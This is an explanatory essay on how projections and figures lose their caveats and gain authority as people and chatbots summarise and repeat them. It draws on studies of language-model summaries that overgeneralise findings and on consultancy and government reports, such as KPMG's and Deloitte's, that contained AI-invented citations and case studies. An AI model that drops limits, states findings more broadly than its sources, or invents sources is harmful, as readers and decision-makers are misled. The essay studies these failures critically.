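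People do not consistently prefer AI advice to human advice, or the reverse. In health, law and retail, consumers have trusted recommendations less when they came from AI than when they came from a person, and the gap was largest in health. In the four studies of *Artificial intelligence or human*, people thought AI was more competent than a person at recommending material products, but preferred human recommendations for experiences. Forecasting revenue is more like choosing a laptop than choosing a holiday, so a board might trust an AI forecast more than a person's, but shopping studies are weak evidence for that.

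Agreement with what the reader already thinks may matter more. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) describes an experiment that separately varied how often advisers agreed with participants and how often they were right. When participants did not find out who had been right, their reported trust in an adviser depended on agreement, not accuracy. Their judgements still responded to accuracy, but more subtly, through changes in their confidence after hearing the advice.

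When a manager asks for a three-year forecast, she chooses the question and supplies the 8%, so the answer will probably agree with her. Feedback can correct a first impression. In InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, Oppenheimer points to research suggesting that people become more sceptical of someone who was confident and turned out to be wrong. But the manager will get no feedback for a long time, and by the time her forecast fails, the board may have approved several budgets based on it.

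### One reader at a time

These experiments give fairly good evidence that confident wording makes people believe an answer more on first reading, and that an attached explanation often does too, for wrong answers as well as right ones. They cannot show whether belief grows as an answer circulates, because no participant passed an answer on to someone who had not seen the original.

When the manager copies £11,145,126 into an email and leaves out the chatbot's explanation, her director loses one reason to believe it. But the number now comes from a colleague, and if Zhang and Schwarz are right, he will assume that she had a reason for being so exact. Discussion might also make people more cautious, as it did in the Nvidia experiment, although those executives were discussing their own forecasts and had no AI forecast.

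## How hedges and sources are lost as a figure is copied and summarised

Several people have usually rewritten the text around a number before it reaches a board. Suppose an analyst uses the sales manager's inputs to work out how far third-year revenue could vary. Revenue comes to £9.8m if customers leave twice as fast as expected, and £12.6m if the 8% growth already allows for departures. The analyst gives both figures in a note, which leads to four more documents over the next month.

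| Document | What the reader sees | What has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's note | Between £9.8m and £12.6m in year three, if sales grow by 8% a year, which is the sales manager's guess | Nothing yet |
| Finance manager's summary | About £11.2m in year three, assuming 8% growth | The range, and the fact that the 8% is a guess |
| Slide | Year 3 revenue: £11.2m (Finance) | The word "about" and the growth assumption |
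| Dashboard tile | Revenue outlook: £11.2m, with a green arrow and "+12%" | Any sign of who produced the number |
| Board paper | Revenue will reach £11.2m by year three (source: company dashboard) | The word "outlook" |

Each of these steps was ordinary. The finance manager wanted one number for a summary, a slide has little room for assumptions, and a tile has even less. But £11.2m is only the midpoint between two extremes, and the analyst never called it likely.

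Suppose the board wants to lease the second warehouse, which will pay for itself only if revenue passes £10.5m. The analyst's note shows that revenue might fall short, but a director who has only the board paper cannot see this. If she looks up the paper's source, she finds the same £11.2m on the dashboard.

### Uncertainty absorption

The organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon called this process uncertainty absorption in *Organizations* (1958). Someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The recipient can rarely check it, so they have to judge it mainly by how much they trust the sender.

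March and Simon thought large organisations needed this. Nobody has time to read everything, so somebody has to judge what the evidence shows, and that person gains influence over what the others decide. In the example, that person is the finance manager, who may have spent ten seconds choosing the midpoint.

Losing the caveats does not by itself make anyone believe a number more. An experienced director knows that summaries leave things out, and may read £11.2m as "somewhere around eleven". She has then mentally restored some of the range that the document dropped, and the reification gap need not widen. It widens only if something also keeps belief high or raises it, and repetition may do that.

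### One claim, many citations

In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate how likely plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. For statements repeated in every session, the average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7 on a seven-point scale. Psychologists have found this many times since and call it the illusory truth effect. The rise was small, and most of it came in the second session. A director who sees £11.2m on a slide, a dashboard tile and a board paper might therefore become slightly more confident in the figure, but repetition alone is unlikely to make her certain.

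She may also mistake the three documents for three pieces of evidence. Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil tested for this mistake in *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019). Participants were as confident in a conclusion when all the reports of it relied on one primary source as when the reports relied on several independent ones. This was true even when they had just said that independent sources were more believable. Two AI forecasts that copied the same market price would presumably mislead them in the same way.

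In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced a claim through the medical literature. The claim was that beta amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, is also produced in the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis and injures those muscles. He found 242 English-language papers in the PubMed database that addressed the claim, with 675 relevant citations.

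Ten early papers had laboratory data on the question. Four supported the claim and six weakened or refuted it, but the four received 94% of the citations to these data. Many later papers supported the claim without presenting data of their own, and some cited a hypothesis as if it were an established fact. Greenberg obtained grant applications through a freedom of information request and found the same distortions in them, sometimes used to justify funding.

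He also counted citation paths, the routes a reader could follow through references from one paper back to another, and found 220,553 that supported the claim. A small example shows how a few hundred citations can produce so many. Suppose a laboratory publishes one experiment, and ten later papers each cite it and every paper published in between. The first has one route back to the experiment. The second has two, one direct and one through the first paper, and the third has four. The tenth has 512, and the ten papers have 1,023 in total, all leading to the same experiment.

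Greenberg's network is good evidence that claims can become firmer as they circulate, even without new evidence, which is most of what strict reification requires. But he studied what authors wrote and did not ask readers what they believed. He also studied only one claim in one small field, so we can infer little from his numbers about how often this happens.

### What language models do to a careful conclusion

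A finance manager might now ask a chatbot to summarise the analyst's note. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested how well ten models preserved the limits of scientific findings, using 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles, mostly from leading journals.

They counted a conclusion as general if it described a whole class of people or things instead of the ones studied, used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action. A summary overgeneralised if its conclusion was general and the original's was not.

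One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, given weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Meta's model LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised this as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the doses, the 26 weeks, the placebo and the body mass index, and the word "safe" was not in the original conclusion.

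The newer models each summarised 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of these already had general conclusions, so a model could overgeneralise only the other 80. The table shows how many of those 80 it did, first when the researchers simply asked for a summary and then when they added an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies:

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |
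| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |

Asking for accuracy helped Claude 3.5 but made the other three models worse, DeepSeek much worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest an analogy with people told not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test it. Reducing the randomness of the output to zero helped, cutting the odds of a general conclusion by 76%, but ordinary chatbot users often have no such setting.

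The researchers compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with expert summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The expert summaries were not significantly more general than the articles themselves. The odds of containing a general conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'.

The paper's abstract gives this odds ratio as "nearly five times more likely", which a reader could easily take to mean five times the percentage. This wording is a human example of a qualifier getting lost in an abstract. Odds exaggerate the difference when the percentages are high. For LLaMA 3.3, the odds ratio against the original abstracts was 39, while the share of texts with general conclusions rose from 20% to 89%, about four and a half times.

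The experts are also a high standard for comparison, because they know medicine and write for doctors. A finance manager summarising for a slide is in a hurry and may want the number to look good. Peters and Chin-Yee cite earlier research in which scientists and science reporters often overgeneralised too. So the comparison shows that these models were worse than careful specialists, but not whether they were worse than ordinary office workers.

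### Tense, scope and hedges

Some of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted were slight. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine; in the summary, coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Many readers would accept that change.

Changes of tense may account for much of the result. In every test of the older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that moved from the past to the present tense. A change of tense matters less in a sales forecast, which is already about the future. The dulaglutide summary is closer to the finance manager's problem, because it dropped the numbers and conditions readers need to judge how far the finding applies.

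The study did not measure the loss of words like "may" and "suggests" either, and Peters and Chin-Yee note that the broadened claims often contained them. A summary can therefore sound cautious while applying a result to far more people than the researchers studied, just as "revenue may reach £11.2m" sounds cautious but leaves the board unaware that £9.8m is possible.

### Whether newer models do better

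Between January 2024 and March 2025, newer models mostly did worse than older ones. With the simple request, general conclusions appeared in 34 of 100 summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 by GPT-4 Turbo and 65 by ChatGPT-4o, then fell to 41 with ChatGPT-4.5. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries never differed significantly from the originals. But general conclusions also became more common in Claude's summaries, rising from 19 with Claude 2 to 31 with Claude 3.5 and 40 with Claude 3.7, and Claude 3.7's difference from the originals only narrowly missed statistical significance.

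The researchers suspect that models learn to give confident, widely applicable answers because the people who rate answers during training prefer them. That is plausible, and would also explain why more capable models did not write more careful summaries. Companies have since replaced all these models, so the percentages and the trend may not hold for a chatbot in late 2026.

Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, points out that copyright and paywalls may leave a model with only a paper's abstract. He gave full articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model, and asked it to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed their main result in each article's abstract, discussion and conclusion. About 14,000 articles had all three ratings.

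In six of the eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. In the humanities and social science journals, it was similarly strong in every section. A model that reads only abstracts would therefore tend to miss the authors' most cautious account of their findings.

Thelwall used only one model and one publisher, and did not test whether this makes the model's answers overconfident. He also did not compare its ratings with human ones, because he considered how a model reads the text to be what matters here. The authors wrote the stronger abstracts themselves, so in this case people removed the caution before a model was involved. People writing an executive summary could remove the caution from a business plan in the same way.

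### Summarising a summary

The £11.2m figure went through four rewrites, and the risk of losing a limit accumulates with each one. If every rewrite overgeneralised at ChatGPT-4o's rate of 48 in 80, only about 3% of careful conclusions would still have their limits after four rewrites. At Claude 3.5's best rate, 8 in 80, about 66% would. This assumes that every rewrite is equally likely to drop a limit and that a lost limit never returns. The first assumption may be too pessimistic, because a limit that survives one summary may be more likely to survive the next.

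Researchers have run chains like this with language models. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Jérémy Perez and colleagues had models repeatedly rephrase, continue or take inspiration from a text. Properties such as positivity and toxicity tended to drift towards particular levels, and drifted more when the instructions were open-ended. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Amr Mohamed and colleagues had models translate texts back and forth between languages. Errors accumulated, though tighter prompts reduced them.

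The first study tracked tone, difficulty and length, and the second tracked how well the content survived translation. Neither followed a range or a stated probability through successive business summaries, so they support the general idea that losses build up but don't show at what rate hedges are lost.

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), by Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier, describes an experiment with people that came closer to measuring belief. Participants in chains of ten passed on information about the benefits and harms of triclosan, an antibacterial agent. The messages became shorter and less accurate. Participants also altered them to fit what they already thought about the risk, and these changes influenced people further along the chain.

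If a sales forecast behaves like this, people won't necessarily believe it more each time someone passes it on. Belief would rise in a company whose managers already expect growth, and might fall in one whose managers are worried. The leisure club's officers were reluctant to spend before they saw any spreadsheet, so they would have readily passed on its gloomy conclusion.

### The KPMG report

KPMG's *Total Experience* (2025) shows how far unsupported claims can spread. The accounting and consulting firm publishes this report on customer service every year. The 2025 edition, published in October, drew on 80,594 interviews in 16 countries and was about "agentic" AI, meaning systems that can act with some independence. It described companies around the world that were supposedly already using such systems, and supported these case studies with 45 endnotes.

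According to *Chasing the Hallucinations*, a review by GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text and faulty citations, only five of the endnotes pointed accurately to real sources. Another 28 had altered or invented details, usually a wrong title, and 12 were too vague to trace. One endnote for a claim about AI agents at a Japanese railway led to a 2019 press release that did not mention AI. The "agents" in the source for a claim about the telecoms company KPN were human beings.

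GPTZero also judged whether the 33 sources it could identify supported the case studies. Twelve did, seven did in part and 14 did not. A faulty citation was a poor sign that a claim was false. Six of the 16 citations that GPTZero classed as hallucinations led to a source that supported the text, while only one of the five accurate citations led to a source that fully supported it.

One of those five was for a claim that the Swiss bank UBS used AI agents in investment advice, risk management and compliance. The endnote correctly gave the title of a real magazine article, so a reader who checked only that the article existed would have found nothing wrong. *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, a *Financial Times* article from June 2026 on Swissinfo, reported that UBS called the claim "factually incorrect". Swiss Federal Railways called the claim about its own AI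 agents "not accurate", and Transport for London called another "misleading".

KPMG had also written that the health service in Greater Manchester used AI to predict readmissions and triage patients, but the press release behind this claim was about a tool for lung cancer. KPMG took the report down and said it was reviewing the circumstances. In its statement, KPMG reminded staff to check AI output but did not explain how the errors arose. GPTZero concluded that a language model wrote much of the material, based on the pattern of mistakes and on its own AI-text detector, which rated several of the case studies as likely AI-generated. Both are reasonable but indirect evidence.

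### Who had repeated it by then

The report had been public for eight months, in several national editions that were nearly identical except for their forewords and contact details. Someone searching the web could have found several KPMG documents that agreed with one another.

The figure most often repeated was that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority, which the report attributed only to "KPMG research". Customer Experience Dive, a trade publication, repeated it about a week after the report came out. In January, Wilkinson (2026) used it in *Modernising the Contact Center for Always On CX* to introduce a section on AI in call centres, then advised managers to invest in AI agents and treat cloud systems as "non negotiable". Neither article gave a sample size or date for the 55%, because KPMG had given neither beside the figure.

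CXM's *KPMG’s Customer Experience Excellence Report Highlights Global CX Trends* copied KPMG's case study of the energy supplier Octopus word for word but left out the endnote number, 41, at the end. Its readers therefore cannot see that KPMG cited a source, which GPTZero later found supported the claim only in part.

Outsource Accelerator's *Contact centers embrace ‘Total Experience’ in AI-driven CX shift* credited KPMG with finding that companies using cloud platforms and AI agents were improving their service. This is very close to Wilkinson's argument about call centres, so one writer's advice may have been attributed to KPMG as research when it was repeated, although the site could have reached the same reading independently.

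None of these four pieces is known to have repeated the claims that UBS, the Swiss railways, Transport for London or the Manchester health service rejected. GPTZero found further coverage in a trade outlet and a large Czech newspaper, and showed ChatGPT and Gemini citing the report. The report circulated widely for a weakly sourced document, but most of the repetition that can be traced was of survey figures and slogans, with much less of the false case studies. Nobody measured whether readers believed any of it more because it had appeared in several places.

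The criticism of the report lost a hedge too. GPTZero noticed that another KPMG publication, the *CEO Outlook*, gave 71% where this one gave 55%, but allowed that such discrepancies "may have a plausible explanation". An obvious explanation is that 71% called AI "a top investment priority", which could be one of several, while 55% ranked it as "their top" one. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* left out GPTZero's caveat and reported that KPMG contradicted its own data.

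Other consultancies have had similar problems. Raconteur reports that GPTZero found that 16 of the 27 citations in a 2025 EY Canada report were to nonexistent sources, and EY withdrew the report in May 2026. *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) describes a November accusation that Accenture's research contained as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies. GPTZero finds its cases through an automated search for suspicious citations, so they show that large firms publish such reports, but not what share of their reports have this problem.

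### What AI adds to an old habit

Most of these losses can happen without AI. People wrote the distorted papers in Greenberg's network, and a finance manager can reduce a range to its midpoint themselves. Trade journalists were rewriting consultants' reports long before chatbots existed.

AI makes it easier to produce text that looks well sourced. Raconteur cites a *Lancet* study in which 56.9 of every 10,000 biomedical papers contained fabricated references by early 2026, twelve times the rate in 2023. That is still only about one paper in 176. But readers who traced the older kind of distortion back to its source usually found a real experiment, however badly people had described it, whereas an invented reference has no source to find.

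Summarising with a chatbot also changes what the sender knows. In March and Simon's account, the recipient could not see the evidence but could ask the person who had. If the finance manager wrote the summary herself, she has read the analyst's note and can tell a director that the range went down to £9.8m. If she pasted the note into a chatbot and forwarded the reply, she may never have noticed the range. The director still sees her name on the email and trusts the number as her judgement.

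Chatbots can also hide how many times a claim has been copied or summarised. Someone who asks one about investment priorities might get the 55% figure "according to KPMG", whether the model took it from the report or from an article about it. Removing the report from KPMG's website does not correct articles that cite it, or slides that already include the chatbot's answer.

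## How a projection enters a decision: council and government cases

Suppose the board signs a ten-year lease on the second warehouse because its papers include a third-year revenue forecast of £11.2m. The company now pays rent because of that figure, the sales team has it as a target, and the finance manager has built a budget around it. If the analyst points out six months later that revenue might be only £9.8m, she is asking people to redo their work, break a contract and admit a mistake.

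### Why people hold on to a figure they have used

Taleb suspected that sales projections influence people through anchoring, which affects even those who know the subject well. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale showed this with estate agents in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987). The agents toured a house and received a thick packet of information about it, in which the researchers varied the asking price. Agents who saw a price of $65,900 valued the house at about $68,000 on average, while those who saw $83,900 valued it at about $75,000. Only a minority said the asking price was one of their main considerations. In a budget meeting, a department head who thinks £11.2m is too high will probably argue for £10.8m instead of working out a figure from scratch.

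Turning a projection into a target also makes it harder to test. If the sales team has to reach £11.2m, it may offer large discounts in the last month to get there. The projection will then look accurate, although it partly caused the result.

Once a figure is in a budget, the people responsible for it have a reason to play down an error. In 2024, Wellington Water, which runs water services for several New Zealand councils, discovered a $51 million mistake in its cost estimates. According to the NZ Herald, its chief executive told the chairman about it on 1 May, but two days later said the company might be able to manage the problem within its budgets. The papers for the next board meeting did not address it. Reviewers later called the failure to raise it then a "serious misjudgment by management".

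People may also defend a figure because they approved it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had 240 business students divide research money between two parts of an imaginary company. Some had chosen one part for extra funding in an earlier round and then learned that it had done badly. On average, they gave it $13.1 million of the next $20 million, while students who learned that someone else had made the same bad choice gave it $9.4 million. The money was imaginary, so the experiment shows that responsibility can have this effect, but not how strong the effect is in a real boardroom.

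A decision can still be worth keeping after its basis has proved wrong. Breaking the lease, for example, might cost more than renting a half-empty warehouse. To find out whether the directors still trust the £11.2m figure too much, someone would have to ask them whether they would sign the same lease today.

### 330 surplus jobs in Wellington

In August 2025 Matt Prosser, the new chief executive of Wellington City Council, hired the consulting firm Deloitte to look for savings. The council published the result, *Future Fit Pōneke*, on 25 November. According to RNZ's *Deloitte report suggests Wellington City Council has 330 more staff* (2025), Deloitte calculated a surplus of 330 jobs from the number of full-time employees per 1,000 households. It estimated that removing them would cut the workforce by 18.5% and save $33.9 million on average, or about $103,000 a job. The work cost the council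 NZ$435,000.

The figure came apart over the next nine months. Wong, in *Mayor*, a news article from September 2026, lists the errors, most of them from a paper that went to a council meeting in late August:

| What Deloitte did | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Double-counted current employees with vacant roles | The council looked larger than it was |
| Used three-year-old employment data from the Taxpayers' Union, a group that campaigns for lower public spending | Could go either way |
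| Costed everyone at a full-time salary, whatever hours they worked | Overstated staffing costs by $21.5 million |
| Assumed that any role with "project" in its title duplicated another job | More jobs looked unnecessary |

The $21.5 million is an overstatement of what the council spends on its staff, not of what it would save by cutting jobs. The council paper called the assumptions behind the 330 "inherently flawed" and gave 284 as a more accurate number, without allowing for other assumptions that might also be wrong.

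Despite the list of errors, the correction removes only 46 jobs from the surplus, about one in seven, and leaves Deloitte's method in place. The stronger objection is to that method, because a benchmark based on households ignores what a council does. The Public Service Association (PSA), the union for council workers, pointed out that Wellington provides social housing and other services that many councils do not, and that 22,000 more people come into the city each day to work. If 100 of the council's staff did work that the comparison councils do not do, the surplus would fall from 284 to 184, even with no further arithmetic errors. The corrected figure of 284 may therefore seem credible partly because it looks careful next to the original 330.

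### The warning in the fine print

On the day of publication, the PSA (2025) said the report had a note "hidden in the fine print" that its assumptions needed validating and that nobody should rely on them for decisions. This is the union's paraphrase of Deloitte, and the union was campaigning against the cuts, but it fits how the chief executive, Prosser, introduced the report. In Inside Government's *Wellington City Council releases Deloitte report* (2025), Prosser calls it a "diagnostic snapshot" and says the council's job is now to test Deloitte's views.

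If the union described the note correctly, the report contained a precise number and advice not to act on it. RNZ gave the number more prominence, putting 330 in its headline and the warning near the end of the article, in a quotation from the union.

### Did AI write it?

Wong reports that the mayor, Andrew Little, said in a radio interview on 1 September 2026 that "large chunks" of the report were "written by AI". He did not say which parts or how he knew. Deloitte responded to criticism of its figures, saying that it uses AI-enabled tools "where appropriate", that a human must sign off all analysis, findings and conclusions, and that it was satisfied with the report's conclusions. Neither statement shows how much of the text a language model produced.

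Six days after the interview, the PSA union's *Wellington City Council job cuts a short-sighted hit to the capital* (2026) called the document "an AI-penned report". The union had extended the mayor's claim about "large chunks" to the whole report and no longer attributed it to him.

The known errors do not show whether a person or an AI produced the figure of 330. People have double-counted jobs and used old data in spreadsheets for decades, and AI agents that build workbooks make similar mistakes. Even if a model wrote most of the prose, a consultant may have calculated the figure in an ordinary workbook. The case is therefore good evidence about how an organisation treats a consultant's projection, but weak evidence about AI.

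Human sign-off gives a named person a reason to check the figures beforehand, but also a reason to defend them afterwards, as the students in Staw's experiment defended their earlier choice.

### What the council did with the 330

There is no sign that the council adopted 330 as a target. Prosser said in November 2025 that some recommendations conflicted with the community's wishes and earlier council decisions. The council had removed 58 roles in the months before publication. In July 2026 it proposed to abolish 144 roles and create 80, a net loss of 64, according to PSA's *Major Wellington City Council restructure is wrong time for upheaval* (2026). The final decision in September abolished 141 and created 94, a net loss of 47, or about a seventh of Deloitte's 330. The union had reason to blame the report, but it said the council made the cuts because of limits on its budget.

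The figure of 330 could still have had some influence. A loss of 64 jobs looks moderate to people who have spent eight months discussing 330, which is how anchoring would work in a negotiation. But the council also wanted savings to hold down local taxes, so it might have made the same cuts without hiring Deloitte.

Opponents of the report also treated its projection as a plan that the mayor might carry out. In an open letter, the Green MPs Hernandez, Paul and Genter asked him to rule out "any of the outlined cuts". News Wire's *Wellington mayor says large chunks of the $435,000 Deloitte staffing report* (2026) says that people quoted the 330 figure freely in debates about the council's size, but it gives no examples, and a note at the end discloses that AI wrote the article.

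Deloitte's figure of 330 spread, but not everyone who repeated the idea made it firmer. The broadcaster du Plessis-Allan weakened it, writing that "a recent report", presumably Deloitte's, suggested the council might have "a couple of hundred" staff to get rid of. She left out the warning about assumptions, but she kept "suggests" and "may" and gave a lower number.

Deloitte reported that only 20% of the council's contracts were in its central management system, and this finding kept its authority for a better reason. Managers could compare it with what they saw at work, which they could not do with a surplus calculated from households. Prosser agreed in November that the way the council managed contracts was "not best practice", and ten months later the mayor still considered the part on contracts useful while calling the rest "a waste of time".

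### A benefit-cost ratio of 7.7

The same council had already relied on a wrong number, and that one did help settle votes. In 2021 its transport staff compared ways of lowering speed limits and calculated a benefit-cost ratio for each. The option they recommended, limits of 30 or 40 km/h on most streets, had a ratio of 7.7, meaning $7.70 of benefits for every dollar spent.

Carolyn van Leuven, an independent reviewer, later traced the error. Her review is in the papers for Wellington City Council's audit and risk committee (*Ordinary Meeting of Unaunahi Māhirahira*, 2023). Police do not record every crash, so analysts scale up the official count of injuries. Staff applied this adjustment to some data that already included it, which multiplied the benefit from avoiding serious injuries by 1.5 and from avoiding minor injuries by 2.75.

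After correction, the ratio was −1.8, as the *New Zealand Herald* columnist Campbell reported. A ratio can be negative because the staff subtracted the value of drivers' lost time from the benefits before dividing by the cost of signs and road works:

(crash savings − lost time) ÷ construction cost

RNZ's *Wellington hits brakes on speed reductions after cost error* (2023) puts the overstatement at more than $250 million. Since the ratio fell by 9.5, this implies a construction cost of about $26 million, and that a net benefit of roughly $200 million became a net loss of nearly $50 million.

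Staff also choose whether the benefit-cost ratio counts lost time as a reduction in benefits or as a cost. Van Leuven gives an example with $300 million of crash savings, $200 million of lost time and $20 million of construction. Subtracting the lost time from the benefits gives a ratio of 5.0, while adding it to the costs gives 1.36. Staff can therefore make a good option look far better without changing any data, but they can't make a bad option look worthwhile, because both ratios exceed 1 only when the crash savings are greater than the lost time and construction combined.

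Campbell found it astonishing that nobody questioned a ratio as high as 7.7, but it would have looked modest beside the ratios of 23.4 and 22.8 for two other options, which covered a much smaller area. The staff had preferred the larger scheme because its total benefits were greater. Their own tests gave it a negative ratio under three alternative sets of assumptions, while the two smaller options stayed positive throughout. With the error fixed, the smaller options were still well above 1, and the recommended one was not. The mistake affected which option looked best, whereas the council's later correction of 330 to 284 did not affect which option looked best in Deloitte's advice.

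### How the ratio got through two years and two votes

The council paid an outside consultant to review the analysis in June 2021. He was sent links to the spreadsheets but could not open them, and said so in an email. His report nevertheless stated that he had reviewed the spreadsheets. The officer who had built the analysis left the council before the review arrived, and later returned as a contractor to finish the work. The review led to changes in the text but not in the ratios. Nobody sent the consultant the revised version.

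Councillors first discussed the proposal in June 2022 and asked for more work. A majority approved the approach that September, and a newly elected committee approved a draft plan for public consultation in April 2023. Van Leuven describes the ratios as a central part of what councillors saw, but not the only part. Several people told her that decision-makers often treat such ratios as very rational, or even as an "absolute truth", although they are "full of assumptions". Some also thought wanting a good ratio could make analysts less sceptical of their results.

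Tony Randle had requested the analysis in June 2022 (FYI, *Request for the background analysis supporting the Speed Management Nine Options*, 2022), and the council released the spreadsheet to him the next month. He was later elected to the council and obtained the spreadsheet again in April 2023. Another councillor shared it with an economist, who did not notice the double adjustment. On 12 June, eleven months after first receiving the file, Randle reported a possible error. An independent economist confirmed the error within three days, and the council withdrew the plan on 19 June.

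In the council's statement, published by Scoop as *Wellington City Draft Speed Management Plan Withdrawn From Public Engagement*, the chief planning officer apologised and said it was very disappointing to find a mistake in a ratio that had been "externally and independently peer-reviewed". The reviewer had never opened the calculations, so calling the ratio peer-reviewed had given it authority that the review did not justify.

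The council dropped the 7.7 figure within a week, whereas the leisure club's officers kept to their decision after conceding that their model was flawed. The council had less to lose. Nobody had put up the new signs, the original analyst had left, and withdrawing the plan, though embarrassing, was probably popular, since van Leuven heard that about 90% of some 3,000 submissions opposed it.

### The corrected ratio becomes a fact too

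The transport minister, Simeon Brown, then cited the result in a television interview, according to Talking Transport's *Are Lower Speed Limits a Good Idea?* (2024), a post on a transport blog. He praised Wellington as the only council to have done such an analysis and said it had stopped work because the result was negative. The blogger points out that Auckland had commissioned an analysis in 2022, which found $4 to $7 of benefits for every dollar.

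Wellington's calculation also covered only crashes, travel time and construction. It left out any increase in walking and cycling, lower emissions and savings on running vehicles. The economist who confirmed the error had warned that the ratios probably did "not tell the entire story", but the minister's remark did not mention this warning.

The blogger expects a full analysis to give Wellington a ratio of 4 to 7, like Auckland's. That seems optimistic. With updated values for time and for lives saved, Wellington's corrected ratio was −2.6. If construction cost about $26 million, raising the ratio to 4 would take about $170 million in additional benefits. Some of the people van Leuven interviewed thought the omitted items were small compared with those the staff had counted. The minister was wrong about Auckland and too sure about Wellington, but the blogger also relies on a borrowed number.

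### Invented sources in government reports

The speed-limit analysis was finished before ChatGPT existed, and nobody has shown that AI caused the errors in the staffing report. AI use is established in several other government cases, where the visible errors were in the references, as they were in KPMG's report on customer service.

Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, became suspicious when he saw that the report credited a colleague with a book he knew the colleague had not written. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte published a corrected version in October 2025 that disclosed the use of a language model, and refunded more than A$97,000, according to News Wire.

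The department said that the substance and the recommendations had not changed, so no decision seems to have rested on the false material. But Rudge told *The Guardian* that Deloitte had in places replaced a single invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had not been based on any particular evidence. He did not dismiss the whole report, because other evidence supported its conclusions. Those conclusions may well be right, but the footnotes were a bad reason to trust them.

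The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a long-term health workforce plan, published in May 2025. That November *The Independent*, a local news site, reported that the plan cited at least four research papers that did not exist. Researchers credited with these papers confirmed they had not written them. Deloitte said it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations, not to write the report, and that it stood by its recommendations.

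Some of these citations supported claims about whether measures such as financial incentives for staff were worth their cost, which made them more relevant to a spending decision than the Australian citations were. Still, a province short of nurses might offer incentives regardless of the research. Public accounts of the case do not identify a decision that depended on the missing papers.

The Norwegian municipality of Tromsø came closest to acting on invented evidence. In early 2025 it was consulting residents on a plan to close schools, with a background report on research into school size and pupils' welfare. The broadcaster NRK reported in March that it could find only seven of the report's 18 sources. The missing sources included a book attributed to Thomas Nordahl, a well-known Norwegian education researcher, who had not written it. The municipality admitted that staff had used AI,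 and it halted the consultation.

In Tromsø, the invented sources were part of the stated evidence for a pending decision, but they may not have been the motive for it. Councils usually consider closing schools because pupil numbers are falling or money is short, and then look for research on whether children will suffer. If Tromsø worked in this order, the invented sources reassured people about an existing plan. The municipality could easily withdraw the report because no school had closed yet.

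### The errors that outsiders can find

These cases became public only because somebody found the fault, so they do not show how often governments rely on faulty projections. An invented reference is unusually easy to expose, because a journalist can search for the title and establish in minutes, without anyone's permission, that the book does not exist. Discovering that Deloitte had costed part-time workers as full-time was harder, because someone had to compare its figures with the council's own staffing records.

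Suppose consultants write 1,000 reports, of which 50 contain invented sources and 50 contain a serious mistake in a headcount. If outsiders discover 40% of the invented sources but only 4% of the headcount mistakes, newspapers will cover 20 scandals about sources and two about headcounts, although the two faults are equally common. Published cases therefore probably overstate how many of AI's errors are false footnotes rather than wrong assumptions.

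The same filter affects what the cases suggest about how organisations correct mistakes. Wellington and Tromsø withdrew their plans during consultation, when withdrawing was easy and the public was already paying attention. An organisation that finds a mistake after signing contracts has more reason to keep quiet, and one that drops a bad projection at an early internal meeting has nothing to announce. The cases also leave out sound projections that helped people decide well, because newspapers have no reason to investigate them.

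Even publishing the workings may not be enough to expose an error. Outsiders had the Wellington spreadsheet for eleven months, and at least one economist looked at it without seeing the error. If Randle had not gone back to the file in 2023, councillors would probably still have had the 7.7 figure when they voted on the final plan.

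## What checking costs, what it catches and what improves it

Tony Randle found the error in Wellington's speed-limit analysis by examining a file that others had already looked at. Surveys suggest that most people who use AI at work check its output at least some of the time, but it is harder to establish how often, because their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

### How often people check AI output

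In KPMG and the University of Melbourne's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 34% of employees who use AI said they had never relied on its output at work without evaluating it. Another 24% said they had done so rarely, and 42% sometimes or more often. The headline figure of 66% combines the last two groups. About 56% also said they verified the accuracy of AI output always or most of the time. The 66% and the 56% can overlap because someone who checks nine answers in ten counts in both.

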